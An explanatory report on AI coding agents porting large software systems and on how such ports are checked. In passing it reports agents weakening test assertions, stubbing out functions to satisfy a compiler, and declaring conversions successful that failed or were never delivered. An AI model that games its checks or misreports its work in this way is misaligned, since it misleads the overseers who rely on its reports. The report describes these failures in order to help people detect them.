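Krieger, who co-leads a product group called Anthropic Labs, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He wanted faster releases, because the Python version took about half an hour to build for every platform. He redesigned the program during the port, so his agents could not compare old and new files line by line as Sumner's did. His rulebook was a design document, which he tested by having agents look for flaws in it and then running the whole migration. He looked at what had gone wrong, changed the rules and the workflow, discarded all the code and started again, keeping only the third version.

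With agents, it was sensible to test a design by writing two complete versions of the program and throwing them away, which would have been absurd when people wrote the code by hand.

Krieger had no test suite that would work on both versions, so he had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through each and compared the results. He treated every difference as a bug. After the port passed all seven, Claude designed a broader set of tests and ran them overnight, fixing whatever broke. It repeated this for four nights and found small faults that the scenarios had missed. Anthropic says the port took a weekend, but that figure almost certainly leaves out some of the overnight testing.

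The main part of Krieger's port used 27 million tokens, or about 160 per finished line. Bun's port used about 6,500 per finished line, not counting cached tokens. The comparison is rough because Krieger's total leaves out part of the work. He also used a smaller model, Claude Sonnet, for most of the translation, and his compiler took seconds where Sumner's took minutes, so every agent could check its own work as it went. Even so, the gap of about 40 times is large enough to make Bun's $0.31 per line a poor guide to what another port would cost.

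GitHub chose the gradual approach that Sumner had rejected. It used its Copilot coding assistant to port the assistant's own scaffold, the Copilot runtime, from TypeScript to Rust. According to Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, the existing end-to-end tests kept running as the new code replaced the old. For one subsystem, Toub, who led the port, had a main agent session start 15 others, each with its own copy of the code. He estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

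GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this only narrowly true, because Toub's colleagues connected the new runtime to other software and reviewed the changes. The 128 pull requests averaged over 6,000 lines each, and no one read all of the new code.

| | Bun | Krieger's tool | GitHub Copilot runtime |
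|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | Python to TypeScript | TypeScript to Rust |
| New code | About 1 million lines | 165,000 lines | Over 800,000 lines |
| Approach | All at once, same structure | All at once, redesigned, three full runs | Piece by piece |
| Time | 11 days to merge | A weekend, by Anthropic's account | About 14.5 weeks |
| Main check | Existing test suite | Seven scenarios, then tests written by Claude | Existing end-to-end tests |
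| Tokens | About $165,000 | 27 million for the main part | About $120,000 |

GitHub and Bun paid nearly the same for each new line of Rust, about 15 and 16 cents respectively. GitHub's port took 14.5 weeks, and its team kept releasing new versions to users throughout. Bun's port is listed at 11 days, but that excludes the time to its first stable release, which came more than three months after the port began. The gap between 11 days and 14.5 weeks is therefore mostly due to different definitions of "finished".

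The amount of human direction also varies between ports, and may be falling. A Ladybird web browser developer quoted in February 2026 had used hundreds of small prompts to get agents to port part of the browser's JavaScript engine (Willison, 2026). That port produced 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. Three months later, Sumner's agents produced about 40 times as much in less time. Much of that difference comes from the software that ran 64 agents at once, and Sumner had more to spend than most developers, so the difference doesn't show how much the models improved.

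### Objections to the Bun port

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is the harshest critic of the Bun port and had fallen out with Sumner long before. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) attacks Sumner's engineering at length but admits the most important result, that Sumner managed a port Kelley had not believed the technology could do. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which is independent evidence that it uses the Rust version.

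Kelley's best objection is that a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code can't be trusted to catch the bugs in a million new lines. Part of the answer is that tests for a port only have to reveal differences between the old program and the new one. A port that reproduces an old bug is still a correct port. The 19 regressions show that the tests did miss some differences, but that is only one known regression for every 28,000 lines of Zig, which would be a good result for a manual rewrite.

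He also objects that nobody reviewed the code. Sumner replies that two agents reviewed every change and that he read much of it himself. This is better than no review, but the agents that wrote and reviewed the code were copies of the same model, so they may share blind spots. Separate contexts keep the writer's reasoning from influencing the reviewer, but they don't give the reviewer any knowledge that the writer lacked.

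Kelley's criticism of the claimed benefits is better supported. Sumner reports that Bun's Linux program shrank from 88 to 70 megabytes and that Bun ran 2 to 5% faster. But by his own figures, the port removed only 6.8 of those 18 megabytes, and separate work removed the rest. Sumner credits the speedup to an optimisation applied across languages when the program is linked, and Kelley replies that Zig had long supported this too. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a technical reply that favours the port and used two AI models as arbiters, agrees that the gains have mixed causes.

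According to the same reply, Bun's team could have restructured the Zig code to make memory errors less likely, and nobody knows whether that would have been cheaper than moving to Rust. Sumner had planned something similar, but expected it to be unpleasant to work with and to guarantee less than Rust. He says that without agents his team would never have attempted the port and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. So Anthropic spent $165,000 on something it would otherwise have done without, rather than saving the salaries of three engineers for a year.

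Other critics think the port is unfinished. About 4% of Bun's Rust code sits inside "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler relaxes some of its memory checks. Piirainen takes this as a sign that the port did not deliver the safety that was meant to justify it. Bun needs some unsafe code because it relies on large C and C++ libraries, and 78% of the blocks are a single line. The pipe error shows that the boundaries with unsafe code remain dangerous, but the compiler now checks the other 96% of the code far more strictly than Zig's did. The new version also used less memory after 2,000 repeated builds in one process, at 609 megabytes compared with 6,745 for the old one.

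In a Zig forum thread on Kelley's post *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one participant argues that a traditional rewrite would have produced idiomatic Rust. In the participant's view, Anthropic paid to add to its technical debt and will have to pay more to remove it. Sumner accepts that the code needs more work, and always meant to improve it gradually after the release. The two disagree about what counts as a finished port, which is a good reason not to compare Bun's $165,000 directly with the price of a manual rewrite.

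Kelley also points out that Sumner doesn't say how long the new version takes to compile. The Zig compiler, at about 600,000 lines, builds in 16 seconds from scratch and in 90 milliseconds after a small edit. Rust usually compiles much more slowly, and Bun's developers and agents will have to wait out any delay every time they change the code.

Piirainen complained about the wait for Bun 1.4, which Sumner had announced for 7 July and then postponed repeatedly while more than 5,000 pull requests were open. The August release partly addressed this. According to Willison, its notes list over 2,900 fixes and barely mention the port.

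The most important objection for forecasting is that Bun was an easy case because the agents had an oracle, a source they could always check for the right answer. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Gergely, considers $165,000 an incredible deal but thinks Fable works best on hard, focused tasks with clear measures of success. Paul Dix, quoted by Willison, replies that the oracle does not make the result trivial. He thinks agents can produce and refine very complex software wherever people can build a system to verify it and direct the agents properly.

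Building the verification system can be the expensive part of a port, although Dix is right that a million lines of working code is impressive with or without an oracle. Bun's tests had accumulated over five years of development, and the $165,000 doesn't include that work. Krieger's agents wrote their own tests in a few days, but only because they could run the old Python program to get the right answers.

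## Why can a port pass its tests and still be wrong?

Bun's agents could check their work against a large test suite, but it still missed 19 regressions. The gap between test results and real behavior was much wider when Anthropic moved its Messages API, the main interface through which customers and its own apps reach Claude, from Python to Rust. In April 2026, the new version passed about 98% of its tests. But when engineers compared it with the old service on real requests, only about a quarter of the results matched.

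### A week to write, months to check

Traffic to Anthropic's Messages API had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024, and Rust could handle each request with far less processor time. *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core request-handling code in about a week. Verification ran from April until September, when Anthropic moved public traffic to the Rust version. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the new version uses about 70% less processor time per request and took months of testing and human review to get ready.

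Anthropic explains the delay by comparing the port with a sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but is quick to check. Claude's work on mathematical proofs and well-tested codebases can also be checked quickly. In a live service, code can be harder to verify than to write, because users often rely on quirks that no test covers.

Greenblatt attributes agents' success at ports to how easily anyone can verify the results. That explanation fits Bun well, but the Messages API became easy to check only after engineers found a way to compare the two versions on real requests.

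Writing the first version took roughly 5% of the total time, so a forecaster who recorded this port as taking "one week" would understate its duration by a factor of about 20. The months of verification don't measure how much human labour the port needed, though, because agents did much of the finding and fixing of differences.

### How 98% and a quarter can both be true

Suppose an online shop has a service that returns the details of an order. When an order has no discount, the old version leaves that field out:

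```json
{"item": "lamp", "price": 40}
```

The ported version includes the field but leaves it empty:

```json
{"item": "lamp", "price": 40, "discount": null}
```

Because of this difference, a customer's program that checks only whether the field is there might print "You saved null" on the receipt.

Suppose the shop has 100 tests. Two compare the entire reply for an order without a discount, and both fail. The other 98 check something else, such as the price or the response to an invalid order, and they all pass. The port has passed 98% of its tests, but if three quarters of real orders have no discount, only 25% of its replies match the old ones.

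The two percentages differ because they weight the same bug differently. A test suite usually checks each behaviour a few times, however common it is, while in live traffic a behaviour counts every time a customer uses it.

Many small bugs can have the same effect as one common bug. Suppose a reply depends on *k* separate behaviours, and the port gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The whole reply then matches with probability

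0.98^k.

For a reply that depends on 69 behaviours, this is about 25%. Real bugs are rarely independent, but the calculation shows why a complicated reply can be wrong much more often than any one part of it.

A match rate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that a port is only a quarter finished. In the shop example, changing one line of code would raise the rate to 100%. If the port had many small bugs instead, fixing each one would raise the rate only slightly. The rate also doesn't show how many customers would have noticed a problem, because some differences, such as the order of the fields, matter to few programs or none.

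### Tests that check too little

The 98% was also less reassuring than it seemed. An audit of the tests found more than 100 weakened assertions. An assertion is the line in a test that specifies what must be true, and a weakened one accepts results that the original would have rejected. In the shop example, it might look like this:

```python
# Original assertion
assert reply == {"item": "lamp", "price": 40}

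# Weakened assertion
assert reply["price"] is not None
```

The second version passes if the lamp costs 4,000. It also passes with the unwanted discount field.

A weakened test can do more harm than a missing one, because it still counts as a pass and makes the behaviour look tested. Running it on the old program doesn't expose the problem, since the old program passes too. Engineers can find such tests by reading the assertions, or by deliberately breaking the program (for example, making it return the wrong price) and seeing which tests still pass.

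An agent told to make every test pass can either fix the program or loosen the test, and loosening the test is often easier. Bun's agents took a similar shortcut when they replaced functions with empty stubs to satisfy the compiler. So when a developer reports that a port passes every test, it matters whether the old program had to pass the same tests, as it did in Bun's case.

### Comparing the two versions on live traffic

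Anthropic could not write a test for every quirk that customers relied on, but the old API already had all of those quirks. The engineers therefore used it as the reference system:

1. **Copy live inputs to both versions.** This tested the Rust version on requests that customers really sent, in the proportions in which they sent them.
2. **Replay one model output to both.** Claude can answer the same question differently each time. If each version had called the model separately, the replies could have differed even when the code was equivalent. Giving both versions the same output meant that any remaining difference came from the software around the model.
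3. **Group the differences by type.** One bug can affect a huge number of replies. Grouping turns those replies into one problem to solve, and shows which problems are most common.
4. **Have agents reproduce and fix each type.** An agent that can trigger a difference on demand can also check whether its fix has removed it.
5. **Have engineers review the fixes.** An agent could reduce the number of differences by making the comparison ignore them, just as it could pass a test by weakening it. A reviewer can also judge whether a fix reproduces the old behaviour or only hides the symptom.

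Once the comparison was running, the work resembled the later stages of the Bun port. Finding the right way to verify a port can therefore let agents do well at a task they couldn't otherwise be trusted with.

The comparison covers only what users send while it runs, so a rare request may never appear. If one request in a million triggers a bug, engineers who compare a million requests still have a 37% chance of missing it. Copying requests is also riskier when a program acts on the world. If it charges a credit card, for example, running every request through both versions could charge the customer twice, so engineers have to simulate the second payment. The method also needs an old program that already does the job, which is normal for a port but not for new software.

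### Five ways a passing port can fail

The failures in these ports and in studies of coding agents fall into five types, which need different checks.

| Failure | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tests | A remainder function that nobody tested with negative numbers | Running both versions on new inputs |
| Weakened tests | The assertions that Anthropic's audit found | Reading the tests, or breaking the program on purpose |
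| Undocumented behaviour that users rely on | A customer's program that depends on a field being absent | Comparing both versions on live traffic |
| Code that works but is hard to maintain | A correct change without documentation or tests of its own | Review by the people who will maintain it |
| Agents wrongly declaring success | An agent that checks only whether its program runs | A check that the agent doesn't control |

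These failures often occur together. An agent that writes tests too weak to detect a bug will probably also report that the port is finished. More tests will not fix every failure, because engineers can add a missing test only once they know a behaviour matters, and they may not learn about an undocumented behaviour until a customer complains. Numerical error is a further problem in scientific and AI code, where even a correct port may not reproduce the old numbers exactly.

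### Agents that wrongly report success

*Converted, Not Equivalent* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents judge their own ports. It asked agents to convert code for training language models from PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, to JAX. The 45 tasks combined 15 families of models with three training methods. A human expert needed 4.4 hours on average for one conversion, while an agent took about 16 minutes.

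The May 2026 study tested six models in the same scaffold and two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, in their own scaffolds. Each of the eight systems tried every task, which gave 355 attempts, not counting five that rate limits cut short.

The researchers checked each result with a fixed evaluator, whose code and thresholds the agents could not see. It ran the original and the conversion on the same small batches of data with the same random seeds, in three stages:

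1. **Interface.** The new code had to load and accept the same settings and data as the original.
2. **Numbers.** Its outputs, losses and gradients, which determine how training changes the model, had to agree with the original's within a set tolerance.
3. **Behaviour.** The two versions had to stay in agreement over a few steps of training.

A conversion succeeded only if it passed all three. Claude Opus 4.7 in the shared scaffold did best. On its first attempts, 84.4% of its conversions passed the first stage, 39.5% of those passed the second, and 86.7% of those passed the third:

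0.844 × 0.395 × 0.867 ≈ 0.289.

That is 13 of the 45 tasks. Most of its conversions therefore had a suitable interface, but most of those computed something different from the original.

The agents did not notice most of their failed conversions. All eight systems judged more than 90% of their own conversions successful, while the evaluator passed between 0% and 29%. The gap between a system's own estimate and its measured success rate ranged from 66.6 to 97.8 percentage points. In seven attempts, the agent reported success but the evaluator received no converted codebase.

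Song and colleagues trace much of this to agents checking the form of a result instead of its meaning. One task used a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The original code reported two losses, one for the model's ordinary predictions and one for its preferences between answers. The converted code returned the preference loss for both:

```python
# Original
{"forward_loss": 12.49, "method_loss": 0.245}

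# Converted
{"forward_loss": 0.245, "method_loss": 0.245}
```

The agent checked whether the loss matched the number the training program reported, and it did. Several agents made the same mistake with other models.

Using more tokens per attempt did not reliably help. Opus 4.7 used 6.22 million tokens per attempt in Claude Code, compared with 2.71 million in the shared scaffold, but solved one task fewer in Claude Code. When Claude Code failed a task, it used about three times as many tokens as when it succeeded on the same task. Song and colleagues think it kept working because the results of its own checks were encouraging.

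They conclude that poorly chosen checks explain the remaining failures better than limited computing or weak models do. The evidence for this is mixed. They compare a 4.7-fold range in token use with a 2.2-fold range in success, but the second figure leaves out the three lowest-scoring systems, one of which solved nothing. Stronger models clearly did better. Repeated attempts also helped, and Opus 4.7 solved 46.7% of the tasks when it had three tries at each. But a developer would benefit from three tries only with a reliable way to tell which one had worked.

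The low pass rates are weak evidence about large ports such as Bun's, because these agents worked for minutes rather than days, and some failed on interface details that a developer could have corrected quickly. The agents' overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because a gap of at least 66 points is too large to be explained by a few strict requirements. An agent's own report that a port is finished is therefore almost useless as evidence. This was less of a problem for Krieger's port, because the old Python program determined which answers were correct.

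### Passing code that maintainers would reject

A program can pass all its tests and still be unpleasant to work on. In August 2025, METR studied this with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks were ordinary fixes and additions, not ports, and had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the developers' tests for it.

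The agent's code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found that none could be merged without further work. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

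Of the 15 pull requests, only those four provide evidence about code that passes its tests. If half of all such code were ready to merge, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that a sample of four would contain none that was ready.

METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passed its tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted its estimate for this strictness.

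Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to reviewers the way a human developer normally would. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The changes were also small, about 17 lines in the human versions, so the study can't show how maintainers would judge a port of a million lines.

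Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects may do this because developers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have mattered little in METR's second study, where maintainers looked at code that had failed the tests and found an acceptable solution for only one of 27 tasks.

More recent evidence on quality is mixed. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, worked with more than 20 open-source maintainers to build a benchmark that tests whether code is good enough to merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June 2026, reports that even the most capable models of the time struggled with it.

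Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), from the same month, suggests the opposite. Agents must rethink and rewrite the live collaboration system of Proof, a program whose repeated crashes had cut users off from their documents. Two senior engineers who did the same job scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5, the model used for the Bun port, scored 91, while Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in Song and colleagues' study, scored 33.5. One codebase and two engineers are too few to establish that Fable 5 writes code as well as senior engineers do, but the difference between the two models is large.

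Poor code quality is therefore becoming a weaker reason to doubt new ports, but undocumented behaviour is still a strong one. Even an excellent programmer can't tell from the source code alone which quirks customers depend on.

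## How well do agents port the software and hardware stack of AI itself?

Anthropic could compare its two API versions reply by reply because a correct port would give the same reply. Software for training AI models rarely allows such a strict comparison, since even a correct port gives slightly different numbers. The port also has to be fast, and some faults appear only after days of training on many chips. Agents have ported parts of this software at Google and LinkedIn and have moved AI models onto new chips, but the public evidence that these ports are both correct and fast is weaker than the evidence for Bun.

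### When a correct port gives different numbers

Computers round after almost every arithmetic operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In single precision, a common number format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different chips and frameworks add long lists of numbers in different orders, so engineers have to accept any result within a chosen tolerance of the original result.

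A tolerance can hide a real mistake. Many neural networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale a signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. To avoid dividing by zero, these layers add a small constant to the variance. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, point out that the constant is 0.001 by default in TensorFlow but 0.00001 in Flax, a library for building neural networks in JAX. Suppose an agent ports a layer, forgets to change the default, and tests the result on random numbers:

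```python
def normalise(x, eps):
    return (x - x.mean()) / np.sqrt(x.var() + eps)

x = np.random.randn(10_000)       # variance about 1
old = normalise(x, eps=1e-3)      # TensorFlow's default
new = normalise(x, eps=1e-5)      # Flax's default

assert np.allclose(old, new, rtol=1e-3)   # passes
```

With a variance of about 1, both constants are negligible, and the results differ by only 0.05%. But if the signal in the real network has a variance of 0.0001, the new output is larger than the old one by a factor of

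√((0.0001 + 0.001) / (0.0001 + 0.00001)) = √10 ≈ 3.2.

The ported layer passes on a signal three times as strong, which changes the gradients and therefore what the network learns. The network may learn to compensate, but the training run will still differ from the original. Nothing crashes, and the only visible sign may be a slightly different loss curve.

Speed is part of a port's correctness because software that runs too slowly is impractical to use. SmolLM3's main training run took about a month, so a numerically correct port running at a tenth of the speed would have taken about ten months. A short test on one chip is also not enough, because it could not have revealed SmolLM3's random-seed fault.

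### Google's move from TensorFlow to JAX

Google has thousands of models in TensorFlow and wants to move them to JAX, which is better suited to its AI chips (TPUs). Nikolov and colleagues estimate that moving them by hand would take hundreds of engineer-years.

The frameworks differ most in how they handle values that change during training. A batch normalisation layer, for example, keeps running averages of the signals it has seen, and the finished model uses them to make predictions. TensorFlow updates these averages automatically. JAX expects functions to have no hidden memory, so the program that calls the model has to store the new averages itself:

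```python
# TensorFlow: the layer updates its own averages
y = layer(x, training=True)

# JAX with Flax: the caller must keep new_averages
y, new_averages = model.apply(variables, x, train=True,
                              mutable=["batch_stats"])
```

If a ported program discards `new_averages`, training looks normal because the layer uses the current batch during training. But the finished model's predictions are wrong because its averages still have their starting values.

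Many of Google's models also use custom low-level TensorFlow operations that have no JAX equivalent, so someone has to rebuild them from JAX's basic functions. The training loops and data-loading software depend on the framework too.

When Google gave the whole job to one agent, it often lost track of complex models or declared them finished with much of the code missing. Google therefore extended the system behind its earlier migrations and divided the work among three agents:

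1. The planner finds every file that a model depends on, using Kythe, the code index from the identifier migration. It then writes a plan that starts with the components that need nothing else migrated first. Each step adds at most a few hundred lines and has a condition that the finished code must meet.
2. The orchestrator groups related steps and passes the groups to the coder one at a time, with the instructions relevant to each. If a step fails, it decides whether to retry, skip it or stop.
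3. The coder writes the code, builds it and tests it. When it declares that it has finished, the system asks it to check its work against the task once more. It also leaves a summary for the next coder.

All three ran on Gemini 3 Pro and worked from playbooks, written guides to Google's tools, coding style and the differences between the frameworks. An engineer supervised Gemini as it wrote an extra playbook on YouTube's conventions, based on two models that people had already migrated.

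### Checking for missing parts

Google first tested the system on 32 open-source models. For each model, Google ran the old and new versions with the same weights and inputs and compared their outputs. Gemini 3 Pro did so well on these mostly small models that they stopped being a useful test.

The next test used six YouTube models, whose main files ranged from about 400 to 2,900 lines, with up to 13,000 more lines of dependencies. Google switched its main measure from comparing outputs to checklists, because moving weights and internal state between the frameworks could be as hard as the migration itself. Engineers wrote a checklist for each model, with items such as "User embeddings are L2 normalized". Another Gemini agent read the JAX code, without seeing the original, and counted how many items the code satisfied. Google ran each version of the system more than ten times on every model.

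| System | Average checklist score | Scores on the two largest models |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 40% | 9% and 22% |
| One agent with all the playbooks | 36% | 14% and 33% |
| Three agents, no YouTube playbook | 59% | 31% and 42% |
| Three agents with the YouTube playbook | 78% | 65% and 59% |

Every port in the table compiled, including the one that scored 9%. The single agent usually reproduced a model's architecture but often left out the loss functions, the evaluation metrics and details such as how to weight each training example.

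The scaffold nearly doubled the score without a change of model, although it took three to five times as long to run. The playbooks helped only when the planner and orchestrator divided up the work. A single agent given all of the roughly 3,000 lines of instructions did no better than one without them.

Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score would not prove a port correct, because the checklist mainly tests whether the parts are there. Their own sample of migrated code contains an error that a checklist could miss. The TensorFlow original discourages large weights in one layer by adding a penalty to the loss. The JAX version halves the penalty and applies it to every parameter in the model. In simplified form:

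```python
# TensorFlow original
penalty = 1e-4 * sum(w**2 for w in dense_layer_weights)

# JAX version
penalty = 1e-4 * 0.5 * sum(p**2 for p in all_parameters)
```

This error may be in the printed example rather than in Google's production code. Still, a judge looking for "a weight penalty" would find one and miss the error. Comparing the two models' predictions would not reveal it either, because the penalty applies only during training.

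The coder agents also wrote numerical tests, which helped find mismatched types and array shapes even when the outputs did not fully agree. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes a stronger check. For each layer, the system repeatedly adjusts the input to make the old and new outputs differ as much as possible. This would probably catch the batch normalisation mistake, because the difference grows as the input's variance shrinks. The paper calls this mathematical verification, which is too strong, because the search may miss a large difference and checking layers separately can't expose a wrong penalty in the loss.

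### How Google measured the speedup

Google advertises the system as making migration six times faster, based on two production models. An expert took about 16 hours to migrate the smaller model by hand, and an expert needed about 2 hours to review and repair the agents' version, an 8-fold speedup. For the larger model, the times were about 32 and 5 hours, a 6.4-fold speedup. Experts estimated only a 1.7-fold speedup on the small open-source models, because there was little manual work to save and someone still had to read the generated code.

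One strength of the measurement is that Google timed the work until the expert had a trainable model of equal quality, which is a much higher standard than code that compiles. The agents also wrote unit tests, which the human experts had not written for these models.

But two models are a very small sample, and Nikolov and colleagues do not say whether Gemini used the same two to write the YouTube playbook. If it did, the agents had in effect already seen the answers. Many of the migrated models were also not yet in use, so the figures leave out any errors that appeared later. Rogers and Ranganathan describe a different saving, from several engineer-months to a few weeks. That is hard to reconcile with 16 and 32 hours unless their estimate includes much more than the coding.

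The speedup is compatible with the low pass rates Song and colleagues found when agents converted training code to JAX, because nobody repaired those conversions. A draft with several errors can still save an expert most of the work. Automating research engineering depends on automating the remaining work, and Google has automated less of that. Nikolov and colleagues leave fixing unstable training and slow predictions to future debugging agents.

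### LinkedIn's 400 models

LinkedIn is using an agent to move more than 400 production models from TensorFlow to PyTorch, and it tests the models' behaviour more directly than Google's checklist does. ZenML's *AI Agents for Accelerating Model Development and Framework Migration* (2026), which summarises LinkedIn's own account, describes the process as a loop. The agent writes a PyTorch version, then a fixed program scores it and returns a ranked list of problems, such as a missing gradient or a gap in accuracy. The agent gets five attempts by default, and the system keeps the best one.

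The scoring starts with quick checks of structure and style. Later attempts must also train without numerical problems, give the same outputs as the original on the same inputs, and match its accuracy. Short trial runs catch failures, such as a NaN loss, that could otherwise take hours to appear in a full run. LinkedIn also replays several days of recorded production traffic and compares the new model with the one in service, much as Anthropic did with its API.

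ZenML's *Scaling Agentic AI Infrastructure for Production ML Workflows* (2026), based on a LinkedIn talk, explains that engineers write the programs that score LinkedIn's agents, partly to stop the agents from finding ways to score well without doing the job. Keeping the agents from choosing how they are scored removes one cause of the false successes that Song and colleagues found.

By March 2026, the generated PyTorch code had done well on more than 100 public benchmark tasks and had matched the originals' offline accuracy on LinkedIn's internal workloads. LinkedIn was using it as a starting point for production migrations. But ZenML does not say how many models are finished, and it notes that LinkedIn did not report how often engineers had to step in. The figure of 400 is therefore the size of the job, and nobody outside LinkedIn can tell how much of it the agents have done. LinkedIn also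 reports that training became more than 10% faster, but that gain came from tuning language-model training that was already in PyTorch.

### A weather model on a GPU

The most detailed of these accounts concerns weather forecasting rather than AI, but the technical problems are similar. CReSS, a weather model in development since 1998, has about 260,000 lines of Fortran. In *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to move the model's heaviest calculations from a CPU to a GPU. The program has 387 blocks of parallel code, and they ported the 162 that run in a simulation of a 2022 typhoon.

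The port took about 100 hours of supervised sessions, spread over three months and including failed attempts. Hoshino and colleagues would otherwise have planned for months to years. The comparison is rough, because they did not time a manual port and three months falls within that range.

More than half of the development time went into reconstructing the program's running state. To test one block separately, the agent needed realistic inputs, such as the temperature and moisture at 100 million points in a developing storm. Only the simulation could produce these, so the agent added code at more than 2,000 places to save the program's data, ran the original simulation for about an hour, and built a small test for each block from the results.

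At that scale, an agent that is right 99% of the time still makes about 20 mistakes. Some arrays, for instance, exist in full only when a particular option is on, and trying to save one with the option off could crash the run. The agent tended to fix only the mistake it had just seen and restart the simulation, which then crashed on the next mistake of the same kind. In one trial with a shorter simulation and 15 blocks, the agent needed seven runs. Hoshino and colleagues then required the agent to look for similar mistakes before rerunning, and every attempt that finished needed one to three runs.

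An AI training run can take days or weeks, so the same habit would waste far more time there. One sentence of advice fixed it, but an experienced engineer would probably not have needed that advice. The agents were running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models may need fewer reminders.

Once a block had a test, converting it to run on the GPU took fairly little work. In five blocks, a single value fell outside the tolerance. One of these blocks calculated a temperature of 233.16002 kelvin on the old processor and 233.16000 on the GPU, the smallest difference that single precision can represent at that size. The program applies a correction at 233.16 kelvin or below, so only the GPU version applied it. CReSS's developers judged all five differences acceptable. No tolerance could have replaced their judgment, because whether a difference was acceptable depended on what the simulation was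 for.

The tests also failed to catch that the agent had left out a branch of code. Each test used data from a single moment in the simulation, and that branch ran only at other moments. The team discovered the omission after putting the whole program back together.

The final GPU version matched the reference values for the highest and lowest pressure to within 0.006%. Each simulation step took 1.88 seconds, compared with 9.51 seconds on a 72-core processor, making the port 5.1 times as fast. The GPU's memory is about 8 times as fast as the processor's, which suggests that the port is good but could be faster. The test covered 30 simulated minutes on one GPU, so it could not reveal faults in communication between chips.

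### "Runs" and "runs at competitive speed" on AMD and IBM chips

Sensible output shows that a model runs on a new chip. To tell whether it runs at a competitive speed, engineers have to compare its speed with what the chip should be capable of, or with the speed of the same model on a rival chip at a similar cost. Hoshino and colleagues make such a comparison for CReSS, but most of the reports about AI chips do not include one.

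The most striking of these comes from Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, speaking at the chipmaker AMD's keynote, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026). Anthropic had expected getting its software to work on AMD's MI355 GPUs to be a big job. Instead, one engineer connected a rack of them to Claude, asked it to bring up the machine, and left it for the weekend. According to Brown, Anthropic's leading model kept getting faster on the rack the whole time. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, added that Anthropic had told her team it needed no help.

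This is good evidence that Claude can get a large model running on unfamiliar hardware with very little human labour and then keep making it faster, but weak evidence that the model reaches a competitive speed. Brown described a rising graph without giving its starting or final values, or the speed of the same model on Anthropic's other chips. First attempts on a new chip are often very slow, so even a tenfold improvement could leave the model uncompetitive. The model he described was also already trained, and training one is harder to get right.

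Both companies had a financial reason to tell the story. The day before the keynote, AMD had announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's newer chips. According to the announcement, Anthropic already uses MI355X GPUs, so they are probably fast enough for some of its work. It is unclear from the announcement how much of that speed came from Claude's weekend of work and how much from later engineering.

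Smaller ports to AMD chips have the same gap in the evidence. *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend* (Zuhair) reports that Claude Code took 30 minutes to port code from CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, to ROCm, AMD's equivalent. Zuhair thinks the approach may work for simple kernels, the small programs that do a GPU's calculations, but not for complex ones. AMD (2026) has launched ROCm.ai, which gives coding agents information about its chips, and reports that PyTorch and other popular frameworks already work on its newest GPUs. Its published speed tests do not separate the agents' contribution from that of AMD's engineers. AMD also offers Hyperloom, an agent system for speeding up the software that serves models. Hyperloom's reports can list either measured or expected improvements, and only the measured ones are evidence of speed.

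IBM's Spyre accelerator shows how much work can lie between getting models to run on a chip and getting them to run fast. IBM Research's *Integrating the IBM Spyre Accelerator* reports that the chip can now run thousands of models. IBM didn't have to port each one, because it connected Spyre to PyTorch, which let models written in PyTorch use the chip. PyTorch's *Extending Inductor for the IBM Spyre Accelerator* (2026) explains that Spyre's software recently switched from a compiler IBM had built from scratch to one based on PyTorch's own.

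Making the models fast took further work specific to the chip. Engineers had to split calculations into pieces that fit in Spyre's small on-chip memory and change how the chip arranges data. IBM Research describes this work as challenging but reports no speeds. Spyre shows that "runs thousands of models" may not mean running them fast, but it is not evidence of what agents can do, because IBM Research does not mention agents.

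### A full training system

None of these ports covers the complete software for training a frontier model. Google and LinkedIn ported individual models, Anthropic's engineer started with one rack, and the weather code used a single GPU.

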